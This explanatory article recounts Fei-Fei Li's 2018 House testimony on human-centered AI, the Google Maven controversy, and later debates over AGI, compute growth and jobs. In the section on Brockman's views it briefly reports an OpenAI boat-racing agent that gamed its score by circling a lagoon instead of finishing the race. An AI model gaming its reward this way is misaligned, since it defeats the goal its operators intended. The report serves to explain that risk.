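# Fei-Fei Li's 2018 House Science Committee testimony on human-centered AI

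## The hearing of June 2018 and its witnesses

On 26 June 2018 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li testified about artificial intelligence (AI) before two subcommittees of the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. She used her five minutes to argue for what she calls human-centered AI, whose makers draw on the study of human intelligence, try to enhance people instead of replacing them, and let its effect on people guide their work. Tim Persons of the Government Accountability Office and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also testified that morning. A fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, had a medical emergency and took part only in writing.

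The Subcommittee on Research and Technology, chaired by Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, sat jointly with the Subcommittee on Energy, chaired by Randy Weber, a Texas Republican. The hearing, titled "Artificial Intelligence – With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility", ran from 10:37 a.m. to 12:24 p.m. in the Rayburn House Office Building. The main source is the printed record, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which contains the transcript, the witnesses' prepared statements and the answers that all four wrote afterwards to questions from members. Some of the clearest disagreements between the witnesses appear only in those written answers.

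### What the subcommittees wanted to know

The House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018), a short memo from the majority staff to members, lists the hearing's purpose as understanding the state of AI and how narrow AI differs from general AI. The hearing would also cover research aimed at creating general AI. Artificial general intelligence was thus near the center of the agenda, although Li's prepared statement never uses the term.

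Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as recognizing faces or preparing tax returns. Comstock's example was a machine that excels at poker but cannot parallel park. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that works across a wide range of tasks, but the speakers defined it differently. Persons meant a system with intelligence comparable to or greater than a human's across the range of contexts in which humans interact. Brockman gave OpenAI's definition, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is based on output and leaves open whether the machine thinks anything like a person. Comstock began with "intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks", a much lower bar because it sets no level of skill. A few sentences later, however, she was describing machines with human intelligence when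 she said they were decades away. Much of the later argument about timing depends on which definition one uses.

Two more terms, machine learning and supervised learning, recur in the testimony. In *House Science Committee Testimony*, the written statement she filed for the hearing, Li describes machine learning as a family of techniques that use statistical modeling to learn from data. For instance, a program can learn from examples to tell cats from dogs, without a programmer writing out the rules. In supervised learning, the most common form at the time, people first label each example with the right answer. The program predicts a label, compares it with the right one, and adjusts itself to reduce the error, repeating this over the whole collection many times. If the training goes well, it can then label pictures it has never processed. The method needs a great many labeled examples, and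 errors in them limit the quality of its results.

The members who made opening statements had more immediate worries than AGI. Comstock quoted Elon Musk's remark that AI is "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", but called the idea of losing control over machines farfetched and said her constituents cared more about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. Daniel Lipinski of Illinois, the senior Democrat on her subcommittee, asked what would happen to employment as AI took over some job functions, and warned that biased data would produce biased results from "seemingly objective machines". Marc Veasey of Texas, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, was more optimistic about jobs and cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI would generate 2.3 million of them by 2020. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, submitted a statement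 in which she called federal funding for basic research critical and asked the committee to help prevent algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of people.

The Republican chairmen talked about foreign competition. Lamar Smith of Texas, who chaired the full committee, said that by some accounts China was investing $7 billion in AI through 2030, and that the European Union had outlined a $24 billion public-private investment for 2018 to 2020. He compared these figures with the US Defense Department's unclassified spending on AI, "only $600 million in 2016". The comparison with China is weaker than it sounds, because $7 billion spread over the twelve years to 2030 is a little under $600 million a year, about what the Pentagon alone spent in 2016. Carbonell's written statement put US spending on AI research at about $2 billion a year. It also reported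 that one Chinese city, Tianjin, was committing $5 billion to an AI industrial park, so Smith's figure for the whole of China was probably far too low. Carbonell warned that Chinese funding was hard to estimate, so the members had no reliable way to compare it with US spending.

Weber shared the worry. He pointed out that Summit, a Department of Energy supercomputer, had taken first place in the world rankings the day before, and said that big investments by China and Europe already threatened American dominance. Later, after his questioning time had run out, he asked the three witnesses whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in a really bad spot, yes or no, and all three said yes.

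Committee members were backing several bills related to AI. Comstock was an original cosponsor of the AI JOBS Act of 2018, meant to prepare workers for an economy shaped by AI. She was also introducing a bill that day to reauthorize the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and direct it to support AI and data science. Smith and Johnson were introducing a National Quantum Initiative Act, which Smith presented partly as a way to help AI. The committee planned to take up the standards and quantum bills the next morning.

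### The witnesses

Persons was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and evaluates federal programs for Congress. He presented the findings of a GAO assessment of AI published in March 2018, rather than his own views. The assessment was based largely on a two-day meeting of 21 experts in July 2017. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, said during questioning that expert opinion nearly a year old was already a little dated in this field.

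Brockman was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research organization in San Francisco that was about two and a half years old. He had earlier been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day. This gave him new evidence for his view that AGI might arrive sooner than most people expected.

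Carbonell directed the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon and had worked in AI for over 40 years, much longer than any of the witnesses who appeared in person. AI4ALL's *Fei-Fei Li speaks about AI on Capitol Hill* lists him among those who provided testimony, but he testified only in writing. Two members brought up his statement during the hearing, though nobody could question him about it and the other witnesses never had to answer him directly.

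Li was a professor at Stanford University and director of its AI laboratory. Her scientific reputation rested mainly on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs that people had sorted and labeled by what they showed. The podcast episode *My God, This Is a Transformative Power* describes the original idea as downloading a billion images from the internet and teaching a computer to recognize them. The collection led to a contest, the ImageNet Challenge, in which research teams ran their programs on the same pictures and compared error rates.

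Supervised learning needs many labeled examples, and ImageNet supplied far more of them for vision than earlier collections had. Its contest also made good results hard to dispute. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, whose connections strengthen or weaken during training. In 2012 a team that included Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a large one to categorize images, and it did far better than any other method. Brockman wrote in his statement that accuracy on "a difficult standard benchmark" was 75 percent in 2011, before neural networks, and around 98 percent in 2017, compared with about 95 percent for humans. He did not name the benchmark, but the figures are those of the ImageNet Challenge. Researchers in speech recognition and translation took up the same technique. Brockman told the subcommittees that Li's work had helped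 to show what neural networks could do.

Li testified as co-founder and chair of AI4ALL, not on behalf of Stanford. AI4ALL, a nonprofit that introduces high school students from underrepresented groups to AI research, grew out of a Stanford summer program that began in 2015. In 2018 it was expanding to six university campuses.

### Google, Project Maven and the March essay

Li's oral statement left out a third position she had held since 2017, chief scientist of AI and machine learning at Google Cloud, the part of Google that sells computing services to other organizations. She was not hiding it, since Comstock mentioned the post when introducing her, the biography in the record lists it, and her written statement refers to working with Google researchers. But the job had become awkward to hold in the four months before the hearing.

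Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret drone video, became public in March 2018 and drew protest from employees. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 had signed a protest letter by early April. They noted that the technology could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. About a dozen employees resigned.

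At the end of May, reporters obtained internal emails from the previous September in which Li appeared. The fullest first-hand account is The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, had reportedly told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In the emails, Aileen Black of the defense sales team put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and wrote of spending budgeted at $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept read the $250 million as revenue that Google expected, though Black's wording could also refer to the Pentagon's budget for the whole program.

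Li's part in the exchange concerned publicity. Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018) reproduces a New York Times passage in which she wrote, "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She called weaponized AI perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field and said the story would be "red meat to the media". She wanted to protect the theme of democratizing AI that Google Cloud had been building, and wrote that "Diane and I have been talking about Humanistic AI for enterprise".

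Li's emails show that something close to human-centered AI was already a theme at Google nine months before the hearing, and that she worried a military contract would spoil it. Business Insider reported that colleagues criticized her over the emails. In the published passages, she advises on how to talk about the military work but does not argue for or against it. Her research already included cognitive science and computational neuroscience, and the Stanford program behind AI4ALL began two years before she moved to Google, so it would be unfair to conclude that Google's marketing produced the idea. The emails are a reason to ask how far the principle applied when a contract was at stake, which is a separate question from whether the principle is sound.

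Li had made her case in public before the leak, in a New York Times essay published on 7 March 2018, the month the Maven story broke. *How to Make A.I. That's Good for People* (Li, 2018) opens with the field's sudden growth from an academic specialty to something on which technology companies "are betting everything". It sets out the same three ideas that she brought to the House in June, so her testimony was not a response to the leaked emails.

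Google gave way at the start of June, telling employees it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019, as Beavers (2018) reported in *Artificial intelligence debate flares at Google*. That month it also published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. A Google senior vice president confirmed the Maven decision in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), but added that an unnamed company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. By May 2026 Google had a new Pentagon AI contract, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that employees' leverage over such deals now looked limited.

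Li was the only woman among the witnesses. She arrived at the Rayburn building a few weeks after the worst of the publicity. Jessi Hempel's Wired profile, *Fei-Fei Li's Quest to Make AI Better for Humanity* (2018), describes her stopping outside the committee room to photograph its oversize wooden doors. "As a scientist, I feel special about the committee," she said.

When Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked who was bringing people together on AI ethics, Li replied that companies in Silicon Valley were starting to introduce ethical principles, but she did not name any. No member asked her about Maven at the hearing or in the written questions that followed. Foster came closest when, near the end, he raised a classified National Academies study on autonomous drones and complained that Congress was spending too much on fighting the last war. He then asked Li whether AI, like theoretical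 physics, owed most of its progress to a handful of people.

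## Li's case for human-centered AI

Li starts from the claim that there is nothing artificial about artificial intelligence. People inspire it, create it and are affected by it, so they must answer for what it does. Her written statement ends on the same point, that however autonomous the technology becomes, "its impact on the world will always be our responsibility". She supports this by citing the ethicist Shannon Vallor's remark that there are no independent machine values, only human ones.

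Her best argument for the premise came after the hearing. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked in writing whether anyone could guarantee against AI "psychopaths" such as Norman, a captioning program that MIT researchers had deliberately trained on descriptions of violent death. Li replied, in the House Science Committee's printed record, that Norman showed how susceptible current AI was to the data it learned from. People choose that data, so much of a machine's bad behavior can be traced to a human decision that could have been different. Tracing responsibility therefore helps developers see where to intervene, as well as who is to blame.

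Dunn also asked whether flawed humans could create a perfect consciousness. Li declined to speculate, but she compared the problem to science, where people recognized that their perception is limited and easily misled and built a method of reasoning to work around it. She was optimistic that they could do the same for their ethical flaws. The comparison is a bit loose, because no test can settle a disagreement about what is fair as decisively as an experiment can contradict a hypothesis.

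In her spoken statement, Li warned the subcommittees that without proper guidance, AI could widen the wealth divide and make technology even more exclusive. Her written statement does not include this warning. She called the guidance human-centered AI and divided it into three "pillars".

### AI inspired by human intelligence

Li criticized the AI of 2018 as shallow. Much of its recent success came from supervised learning on a narrow range of problems. Programs were poor at extrapolating from a few cases, tended to miss the overall meaning of disorganized information, and could not grasp context or emotion. A captioning program in her own lab once summarized a photo as "a man riding a horse" without mentioning that both were statues.

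Li wanted AI researchers to work more closely with neuroscience, cognitive science and the behavioral sciences. Her example, in a written answer to Comstock, was deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and had "benefited greatly" from Nobel Prize-winning research of the 1960s on the mammalian visual cortex. In the same answer, she cautioned against making AGI the focus of the work. She told Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, that universities and companies were starting to combine these fields, but that AI was only about 60 years old and had a long way to go.

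The statue photo is good evidence for Li's complaint that AI lacks context, but weaker evidence for her remedy of drawing on brain science. It shows that a program lacked context, but not whether brain science or more data and computing power would supply it. Brockman testified at the same hearing that neural networks, "a single simple idea", were matching a surprising amount of human capability as they ran on faster computers. The vision research supports Li's remedy, though it is one case from half a century earlier.

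She also described this pillar differently in her written and spoken testimony. The written version says AI "must be more inspired by human intelligence", which advises researchers on where to look for ideas. When she spoke, she said that the next generation of AI must "reflect more of the qualities that make us human", which sets a requirement for the finished product. A program could handle context very well without working anything like a brain. Li's expectation that AI with a more human grasp of context would understand people's needs better connects the two versions.

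### AI that enhances people

Li argued that AI should enhance people instead of replacing them. She first acknowledged the threat to jobs, citing an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that existing technology could theoretically automate half of all current work activities. She called this alarming and wrote that job displacement would be "a central challenge of the coming decade".

Her wording was correct but is easy to misread, because the estimate concerns activities, not whole jobs. If machines could do half the activities in every job, they still could not take over any job completely. Li drew this distinction when Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, asked whether machines would take low-skilled or high-level work. According to the House Science Committee transcript, she said it was very hard to imagine technology replacing the entire nursing profession, even on the most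 optimistic assessment. But nurses spend a lot of time typing notes into a computer, and a voice assistant could save them some of that time.

Li, who had just spent days in an intensive care unit with her mother, told Lipinski that a nurse there does "hundreds of different tasks" in a single shift. A job like that is hard to automate as a whole, but each tedious task a machine does could leave nurses more time for patients.

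However, time saved on typing becomes time at the bedside only if the hospital keeps the same number of nurses, and it could cut staff instead. Rohrabacher worried that people seeking profit would put lower-skilled workers out of a job. This objection doesn't refute Li, because she was recommending a goal, not making a forecast. But she named nothing that would stop an employer from cutting staff to save money.

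Li did not oppose every use of machines to replace people. She told Weber that machines should help with firefighting, search and rescue, and disaster recovery, partly because "we shouldn't put humans in harm's way if we can avoid it". A robot that enters a burning building so that a firefighter doesn't have to is replacing that person. Her position is better described as a division of labor in which machines take the dangerous and tedious tasks and people keep the work that calls for complex problem solving, bedside manner or an emotional connection with patients.

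### The hand-hygiene project

Li's main example of enhancement in her written testimony was a project at Stanford's children's hospital that used sensors to track whether staff cleaned their hands. She introduced it by writing that hospital-acquired infections kill over 90,000 people a year, "many times more than traffic fatalities".

This is an exaggeration. NHTSA's *2017 Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2018), from the federal road-safety agency, counts 37,133 deaths on US roads in 2017, so 90,000 would be about 2.4 times as many. The 90,000 figure was also out of date. Relias Media's *CDC* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had replaced an old estimate of 99,000 deaths with about 75,000 for 2011. After the hearing, CDC's *Data Portal* (2018) gave about 72,000 for 2015. Both newer figures count patients who had an infection and died in the hospital, whether or not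 the infection killed them. Li could fairly have said "about twice as many". Stanford AI Lab's *Measuring hand hygiene in hospitals* says only that "more people" die from these infections than from car accidents.

The project was further along than her short description suggests. The researchers mounted depth sensors at two hospitals. These sensors record how far away each point is instead of its color, so you can tell what people are doing but can't really see their faces. Software finds each person in the images, follows them from one sensor's view to the next, and detects when someone uses a wall dispenser of alcohol gel. It then matches each use to a person who was nearby at the time and labels that person clean or not clean.

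In *Towards Vision-Based Smart Hospitals*, Haque, Guo and colleagues (2017) tested the complete system during one Friday lunch hour, when there were many visitors. People entered or left patient rooms 351 times and followed the hand-hygiene rules 64 times. Annotators determined what had happened by reviewing recordings they could replay from several angles. The system was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for one undercover observer walking the unit and 72 percent for a team of three.

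Those scores are less impressive than they look. People broke the rules on 287 of the 351 occasions, so a method that detected every entry and exit and marked everyone as noncompliant would have scored 82 percent. A simulated badge system scored 18 percent because it counted anyone who came within a meter of a door or dispenser as clean, and people followed the rules about 18 percent of the time.

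A later paper, *Automatic detection of hand hygiene using computer vision technology* (Singh, Haque and colleagues, 2020), has stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether the software can tell when someone uses a dispenser. The study used images collected by 16 sensors on one hospital unit between March and August 2017. The algorithm detected 92.1 percent of dispenser uses, compared with 85.2 percent for human observers on the unit. It also raised more false alarms, reporting a use in 1.7 percent of the cases without one, compared with 0.6 percent for the humans. Singh and colleagues judged the two equivalent and noted that sensors can cover a whole unit continuously.

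So the technology worked about as well as Li implied. Neither paper tested whether staff cleaned their hands more often as a result, or whether fewer patients fell ill. Li was careful to describe better health outcomes only as the goal. An April 2026 scoping review, *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings*, still calls compliance suboptimal and cites a World Health Organization analysis that put the average baseline rate at 38.7 percent.

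It is harder to say whether the project enhances nurses. Stanford Medicine's *Intelligent Hand Hygiene Support* gives the aim as detecting a missed cleaning and intervening before the person touches a patient. A discreet prompt of that kind would help. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Researchers are working on tech to monitor handwashing in hospitals 24/7*, Li's collaborator Arnold Milstein says that even attentive staff may not know they have skipped a step in a day of hundreds of small tasks.

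But the same sensors can watch employees around the clock. Depth images hide faces, but the software still follows each person across the ward, and a hospital could probably identify them from the shift schedule. Stanford Medicine's *Improving patient safety with bedside computer vision* (2018) presents the idea as a way to neutralize "clinician imperfection", which sounds more like quality control than support. The sensors also take over the work of the undercover observers, so the example does involve some replacement. Li expected the system to give caregivers "greater peace of mind". That would depend on whether the results went to the nurse or to the nurse's manager, which she did not discuss.

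### Concern for human impact

Li's remaining pillar is that developers should consider AI's unintended consequences as thoughtfully as its intended ones. Her first concern was fairness, and she cited a study in which widely used face-recognition software worked best on white men. Her next was interpretability, an AI system's capacity to explain its reasoning, which she wanted because AI was playing a growing part in parole hearings and loan applications. Prisoners and borrowers who can't find out why they were refused have little basis for an appeal.

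Li included privacy and security on her list because AI learns from large quantities of images, text, video and personal records. She didn't mention that the aims on her list can conflict. For instance, an auditor checking whether a lending program treats racial groups equally generally needs to know the applicants' race, which a strict privacy rule might withhold.

Li predicted that AI would inevitably disrupt some work, so she said retraining should start at once. She also said that laws and ethics would have to establish who is accountable as AI's role grew, and that licensing and certification would have to expand to cover technology that performs medical, legal and other regulated tasks "without human involvement".

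Licensing is the most concrete regulatory idea in Li's testimony, since an authority can refuse or revoke a license. It also conflicts somewhat with the goal of enhancing people, because a program that practices medicine with no human involved is not assisting a doctor. Li seems to have hoped for enhancement while preparing for some replacement. In her spoken remarks on this pillar, she mentioned bias, security, privacy and the effect of AI on "laws, ethics, and even culture", but left out interpretability, retraining and licensing. No member asked her about licensing.

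### What she asked for

Li wanted policymakers to discuss AI as actively as they discuss nuclear technology or biotech, and she wanted all three branches of government to learn much more about it. She asked for publicly funded research because AI was "too important to be owned by private interests alone". She also asked for money for science education and diversity outreach, starting as early as possible. When Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked what universities needed most, she said investment in basic science. She told Lipinski that the country should also invest in research on how to assess changes in jobs. In her written reply to Comstock, she suggested that governments could use "even legislation" to keep AI research transparent and committed to the common good.

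Li argued that universities should stop separating computer science from the humanities and social sciences. She proposed joint classes, seminars, institutes and research projects, and told Tonko that AI courses should also attract students interested in law and policymaking. She said companies should better balance the interests of their shareholders with those of users, communities and society, and bring people from outside computer science into their development teams. She welcomed the ethical guidelines some companies had published, calling them "just a start".

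Li attached no budget or deadline to her proposals, and her requests to companies were the least demanding. That is a weakness by her own reasoning, since she also wrote that commercial products "tend to change the world fastest", yet she mainly hoped that the companies developing them would choose to adopt responsible policies.

### Who builds AI, and who decides

Diversity follows from Li's premise, though it is not one of the three pillars. If machine values are human values, it matters which people supply them. Li wrote that women held only a third of high-tech positions and that 13 percent of AI companies had female chief executives, and that the numbers were worse for people of color. She argued that the problem starts early, with girls tending to lose interest in science and technology courses at around 15, usually because they lack peers and role models who look like them. AI4ALL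 was her response to this problem.

Earlier in the hearing Veasey had asked the panel about "doomsday-like comparisons", and only Brockman and Persons had replied. Li came back to the word when Elizabeth Esty, a Connecticut Democrat, asked about diversity. If people woke up 20 years from now and still found a lack of diversity among the field's leaders and practitioners, she said, "that would be my doomsday scenario". She gave Esty three reasons:

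- **Jobs.** AI could create jobs and improve the quality of life, and the field needs all the available talent to take part.
- **Creativity.** A broad range of people adds to innovation.
- **Justice.** Without wide representation, developers could produce face recognition that works best on white men, or programs that make unfair loan decisions.

Of these reasons, only Li's argument from justice, as she put it, depends on the claim that a more diverse team builds a less biased system. Even if that claim were false, shutting people out of a growing profession would still be unfair and wasteful. Li made the case about waste separately in a written answer to Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, arguing "on purely numerical grounds" that the country can't spare any qualified contributors. In the same set of answers, she proposed two remedies for bias: diversity and a better process for organizing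 data that accounts for people's blind spots.

Li had written that ethics, and the laws that codify them, would have to evolve. Bonamici asked how this would happen and "who would determine what is ethical?" Li answered that government, academia and industry would have to discuss this both together and separately. When Bonamici asked whether anyone was convening that discussion, Li pointed to the companies' new principles and to ethicists and social scientists who were holding seminars and classes with technologists. She hoped that government would join in and invest.

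She was just as open-ended with Esty, who had asked whether the field needed ethics centers like those in biology. Li said she didn't know "if there is a single recipe" and suggested centers, institutions, boards and government committees. Her answer was honest and fit the humility she recommended throughout. But she described who should be involved without saying who decides when they disagree, or what happens to a company that ignores the decision. If a hospital wanted to discipline nurses based on data from its hand-washing sensors, the managers could cite patient safety and the nurses could cite privacy. Human-centered AI includes both concerns, and Li offered no way to choose between them.

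## The dispute over general AI and jobs

Li talked mostly about AI that already existed, while Brockman had come to talk about AGI. Lipinski noticed that Brockman seemed to expect AGI much sooner than the GAO did, and asked whether the GAO was missing something. Brockman replied that he didn't know the GAO's report well enough to comment, and explained his own reasoning instead.

### Four views of AGI

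Brockman said that nobody could rule out AGI arriving soon, though he never predicted that it would. While computing power kept growing so quickly, he said, "we're in a fog". This modest claim is hard to refute, and it was enough to support his call for policymakers to prepare early and measure progress.

He told the subcommittees that the core danger was rapid change, and he described several ways it could go wrong. A machine might pursue a goal its operator had specified badly, malicious people might subvert a system already in use, or an economy might grow out of control "for its own sake" without improving anyone's life. In his written answers, in the House Science Committee record, he gave an example of a badly specified goal. OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for a high score, assuming it would learn to finish the race quickly. The program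 instead found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. He gave no such example of a runaway economy and did not explain how one would come about.

Persons said that AGI was unlikely to be fully achieved for decades, "if at all". His written statement was milder and attributed the view to "some observers". When Lipinski asked him to respond to Brockman, he argued that human intelligence is hard to mimic when nobody has really defined or understood it. That is a reasonable objection to building a copy of the human mind, but it is much weaker against OpenAI's output-based definition.

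Carbonell recalled that in 1956 the founders of AI expected computers to reproduce human thought soon, and he called AGI "an aspirational goal" to approach one step at a time. One step was transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned on one task to a related one. A person who can drive a car can manage a small truck after a few awkward moments, but software moved from a self-driving car to a truck would misjudge distances, because the camera sits higher, and would brake and turn incorrectly. Carbonell thought progress on many such problems would eventually combine into broader systems, and he listed "AI is impossible" among the common myths.

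Li cautioned in writing against making AGI the focus because researchers did not agree that the distinction between AI and AGI was necessary, or even that it made sense, and because AI was already affecting finance, criminal justice and healthcare. Hempel's Wired profile also reported that Li thought existential fears were getting too much attention.

She has kept to this position. Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li* quotes her as more concerned about risks that are "here and now". In Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*, she is less convinced than Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI could threaten humanity's existence, though she thinks people should discuss it. One reason she gives, in Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI* (2024), is that AI is a physical system that sits in data centers and is tethered to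 human society. But a program can act wherever it has a network connection, so the location of its hardware offers only limited reassurance.

Her point about attention is stronger, though Brockman partly answered it. He agreed that bias, privacy and transparency needed serious attention, but wrote that companies already had the most incentive to fix those problems, while AGI was neglected. Li was less impressed by what companies had done so far, and might fairly have replied that they could fail to fix the problems despite that incentive.

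### The compute figures

Brockman's main evidence was an OpenAI study of compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase overall. He compared this with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer hardware, which he described as a doubling every 18 months.

The arithmetic works:

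- A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings, since 2^18.2 ≈ 300,000.
- At 3.5 months each, 18.2 doublings take about 64 months.
- Moore's law gives 64/18 ≈ 3.5 doublings over the same span, and 2^3.5 is roughly 12.

Brockman described the period as six years, which slightly overstates its length. Six full years at that pace would have produced a roughly 1.5-million-fold increase.

If ordinary hardware progress accounts for a factor of 12, the remaining factor of 25,000 must have come from developers using many more chips at once, running them for longer and switching to chips better suited to neural networks. Most of these changes cost money, and no company can keep doubling its spending every few months for long.

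Even so, Brockman expected the trend to continue for at least five more years. He asked the members to imagine a phone battery that lasts a day, then one that lasts 800 years and then, five years later, one that lasts 100 million years. The last step is a 125,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings, which matches his pace of one doubling every 3.5 months for five years.

Growth turned out to be slower. Sevilla and Roldán of the research group Epoch AI (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, estimated that compute grew four to five times per year from 2010 to 2024, doubling every five to six months. Five years at that rate gives an increase of 1,000 to 3,000 times, so Brockman's extrapolation was too high by a factor of roughly 40 to 120. But he was right that compute would keep growing much faster than most people were used to, since Moore's law would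 have given only a factor of ten.

### Brain science or more compute?

Li and Brockman disagreed about AGI partly because they differed on what AI still lacked. Li looked to neuroscience and cognitive science to supply it, while Brockman looked mainly to larger neural networks of a kind devised in the 1980s. In a written answer, though, Brockman said he expected "many AGI-relevant insights" to come from outside machine learning. So they disagreed mainly about how far developers could get with more compute and data before they needed such insights.

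Li's best evidence was historical. The vision research she cited to Comstock was by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found cells in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field. Other cells combine their signals. Convolutional neural networks, the type that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, are arranged similarly. Small detectors scan the whole picture, and later layers combine their outputs.

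The design borrowed from the cortex was helpful, but later work showed that enough training data could make up for its absence. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into patches and fed them to a transformer, a type of network originally designed for translating text. Trained on ImageNet alone, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks. After training on about 300 million images, it matched or beat them.

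Li had complained that AI was poor at learning from a few examples and at understanding context. On the first point, the evidence since 2018 mostly favors Brockman. He mentioned in passing that a recent OpenAI network had "learned by reading 7,000 books". This was the first GPT model, which OpenAI had released about two weeks before the hearing. Its successor GPT-3 had a similar design and was over a thousand times larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 could often do a new task after a handful of examples in the user's request, with no further training, and that larger models did this better than smaller ones.

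The ARC-AGI tests are a harder check because they use puzzles meant to be unfamiliar. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver gets a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent, according to an ARC Prize result that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

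ARC-AGI-3 tests solvers in small interactive environments. The best models scored under 1 percent when it launched in March 2026. That November, Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so performance still depends a lot on the software around the model.

I don't think compute alone explains this. Recent models also improved through reinforcement learning, a method of trial, error and reward with roots in the psychology of animal learning. A model that can learn a puzzle from three examples has already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which is not how people learn. Li was right about that difference, but the results give little support to the idea that machines had to become more like people to improve.

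Li later put less weight on imitation. In New America's *Fei Fei Li Transcription* (2019), an interviewer asked her whether augmenting people meant understanding human intelligence in order to mimic it. She agreed that it meant understanding human intelligence but said, "I don't think it's necessarily mimicking". She thought machines and people should each do what they do best.

### Spatial intelligence

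Context is harder to score than puzzle-solving, and Li now researches one part of it. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs to work on spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in a three-dimensional world. In her 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she acknowledged that AI can analyze pictures and answer questions about them, which the captioning program that missed the statues could hardly do. But she called language models "wordsmiths in the dark". She wrote that even the best models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and that they could not navigate mazes or predict basic physics.

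Some of this may already be out of date, given how fast scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose the following year. But the benchmark's environments are much simpler than a kitchen or a hospital ward, and a model could master them and still be unable to guide a robot safely around a bed. Li also has a commercial interest in the argument, because World Labs sells a tool for generating 3D worlds.

Her proposed solution is the "world model", a system that can generate a consistent environment, accept images and actions as well as text, and predict what happens next. She bases the case for it on how perception evolved in animals. But the research problems she lists are finding a suitable training objective, obtaining very large amounts of visual data and designing new networks. She hopes to use existing images and video at a scale comparable to the text used to train language models. This is much closer to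 Brockman's position in 2018 than to her own first pillar, although she doesn't think scaling up today's designs will be enough.

Brockman had also suggested simulating robots, because a simulation can produce as much training data as the available computers allow. In July 2026, World Labs announced that it was buying SceniX, a robotics simulation company. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses how simulation could help and why robots may need a fundamentally different kind of training from language models. Li could still be right that language is not enough, even if the remedy requires a lot of compute.

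### How close AI has come to Brockman's definition

OpenAI's requirement that AGI outperform humans at most valuable work is demanding but at least partly measurable. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least equal to the paid professional's work.

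The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

By this measure, AI has not met Brockman's definition. A score of 41.3 percent is below half, and "at least as good" is an easier standard than "outperform". The index also leaves out physical labor and work that requires talking to the client or cooperating with a team. Brockman told Weber that his definition included starting companies and cleaning up disaster sites.

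The best score on the index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. Anyone who still expects AGI to take decades has to explain why progress will stop, or argue that the work outside the index is much harder, which it may well be. Systems that people use every day already meet Comstock's looser definition of AGI.

### What the witnesses expected for jobs

None of the witnesses predicted mass unemployment. Carbonell went furthest and called it a myth. He pointed out that people had made similar predictions after every major technological advance, that employment was higher after the industrial revolution than before it, and that US unemployment was very low at the time of the hearing. He expected AI to displace workers in some fields and create well-paid jobs in others, but admitted that "we simply do not know them in any detail".

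Persons made the same historical argument and was just as uncertain, telling Lipinski that "nobody really knows". He thought call-center and retail workers were especially vulnerable in the near term, and that demand for skills that complement AI would grow later. His example was electronic toll collection, which might have eliminated toll collectors' jobs but freed them "to perhaps do other things". He had no information about what the toll collectors did next, but he wanted better data and suggested that the Bureau of Labor Statistics could collect it.

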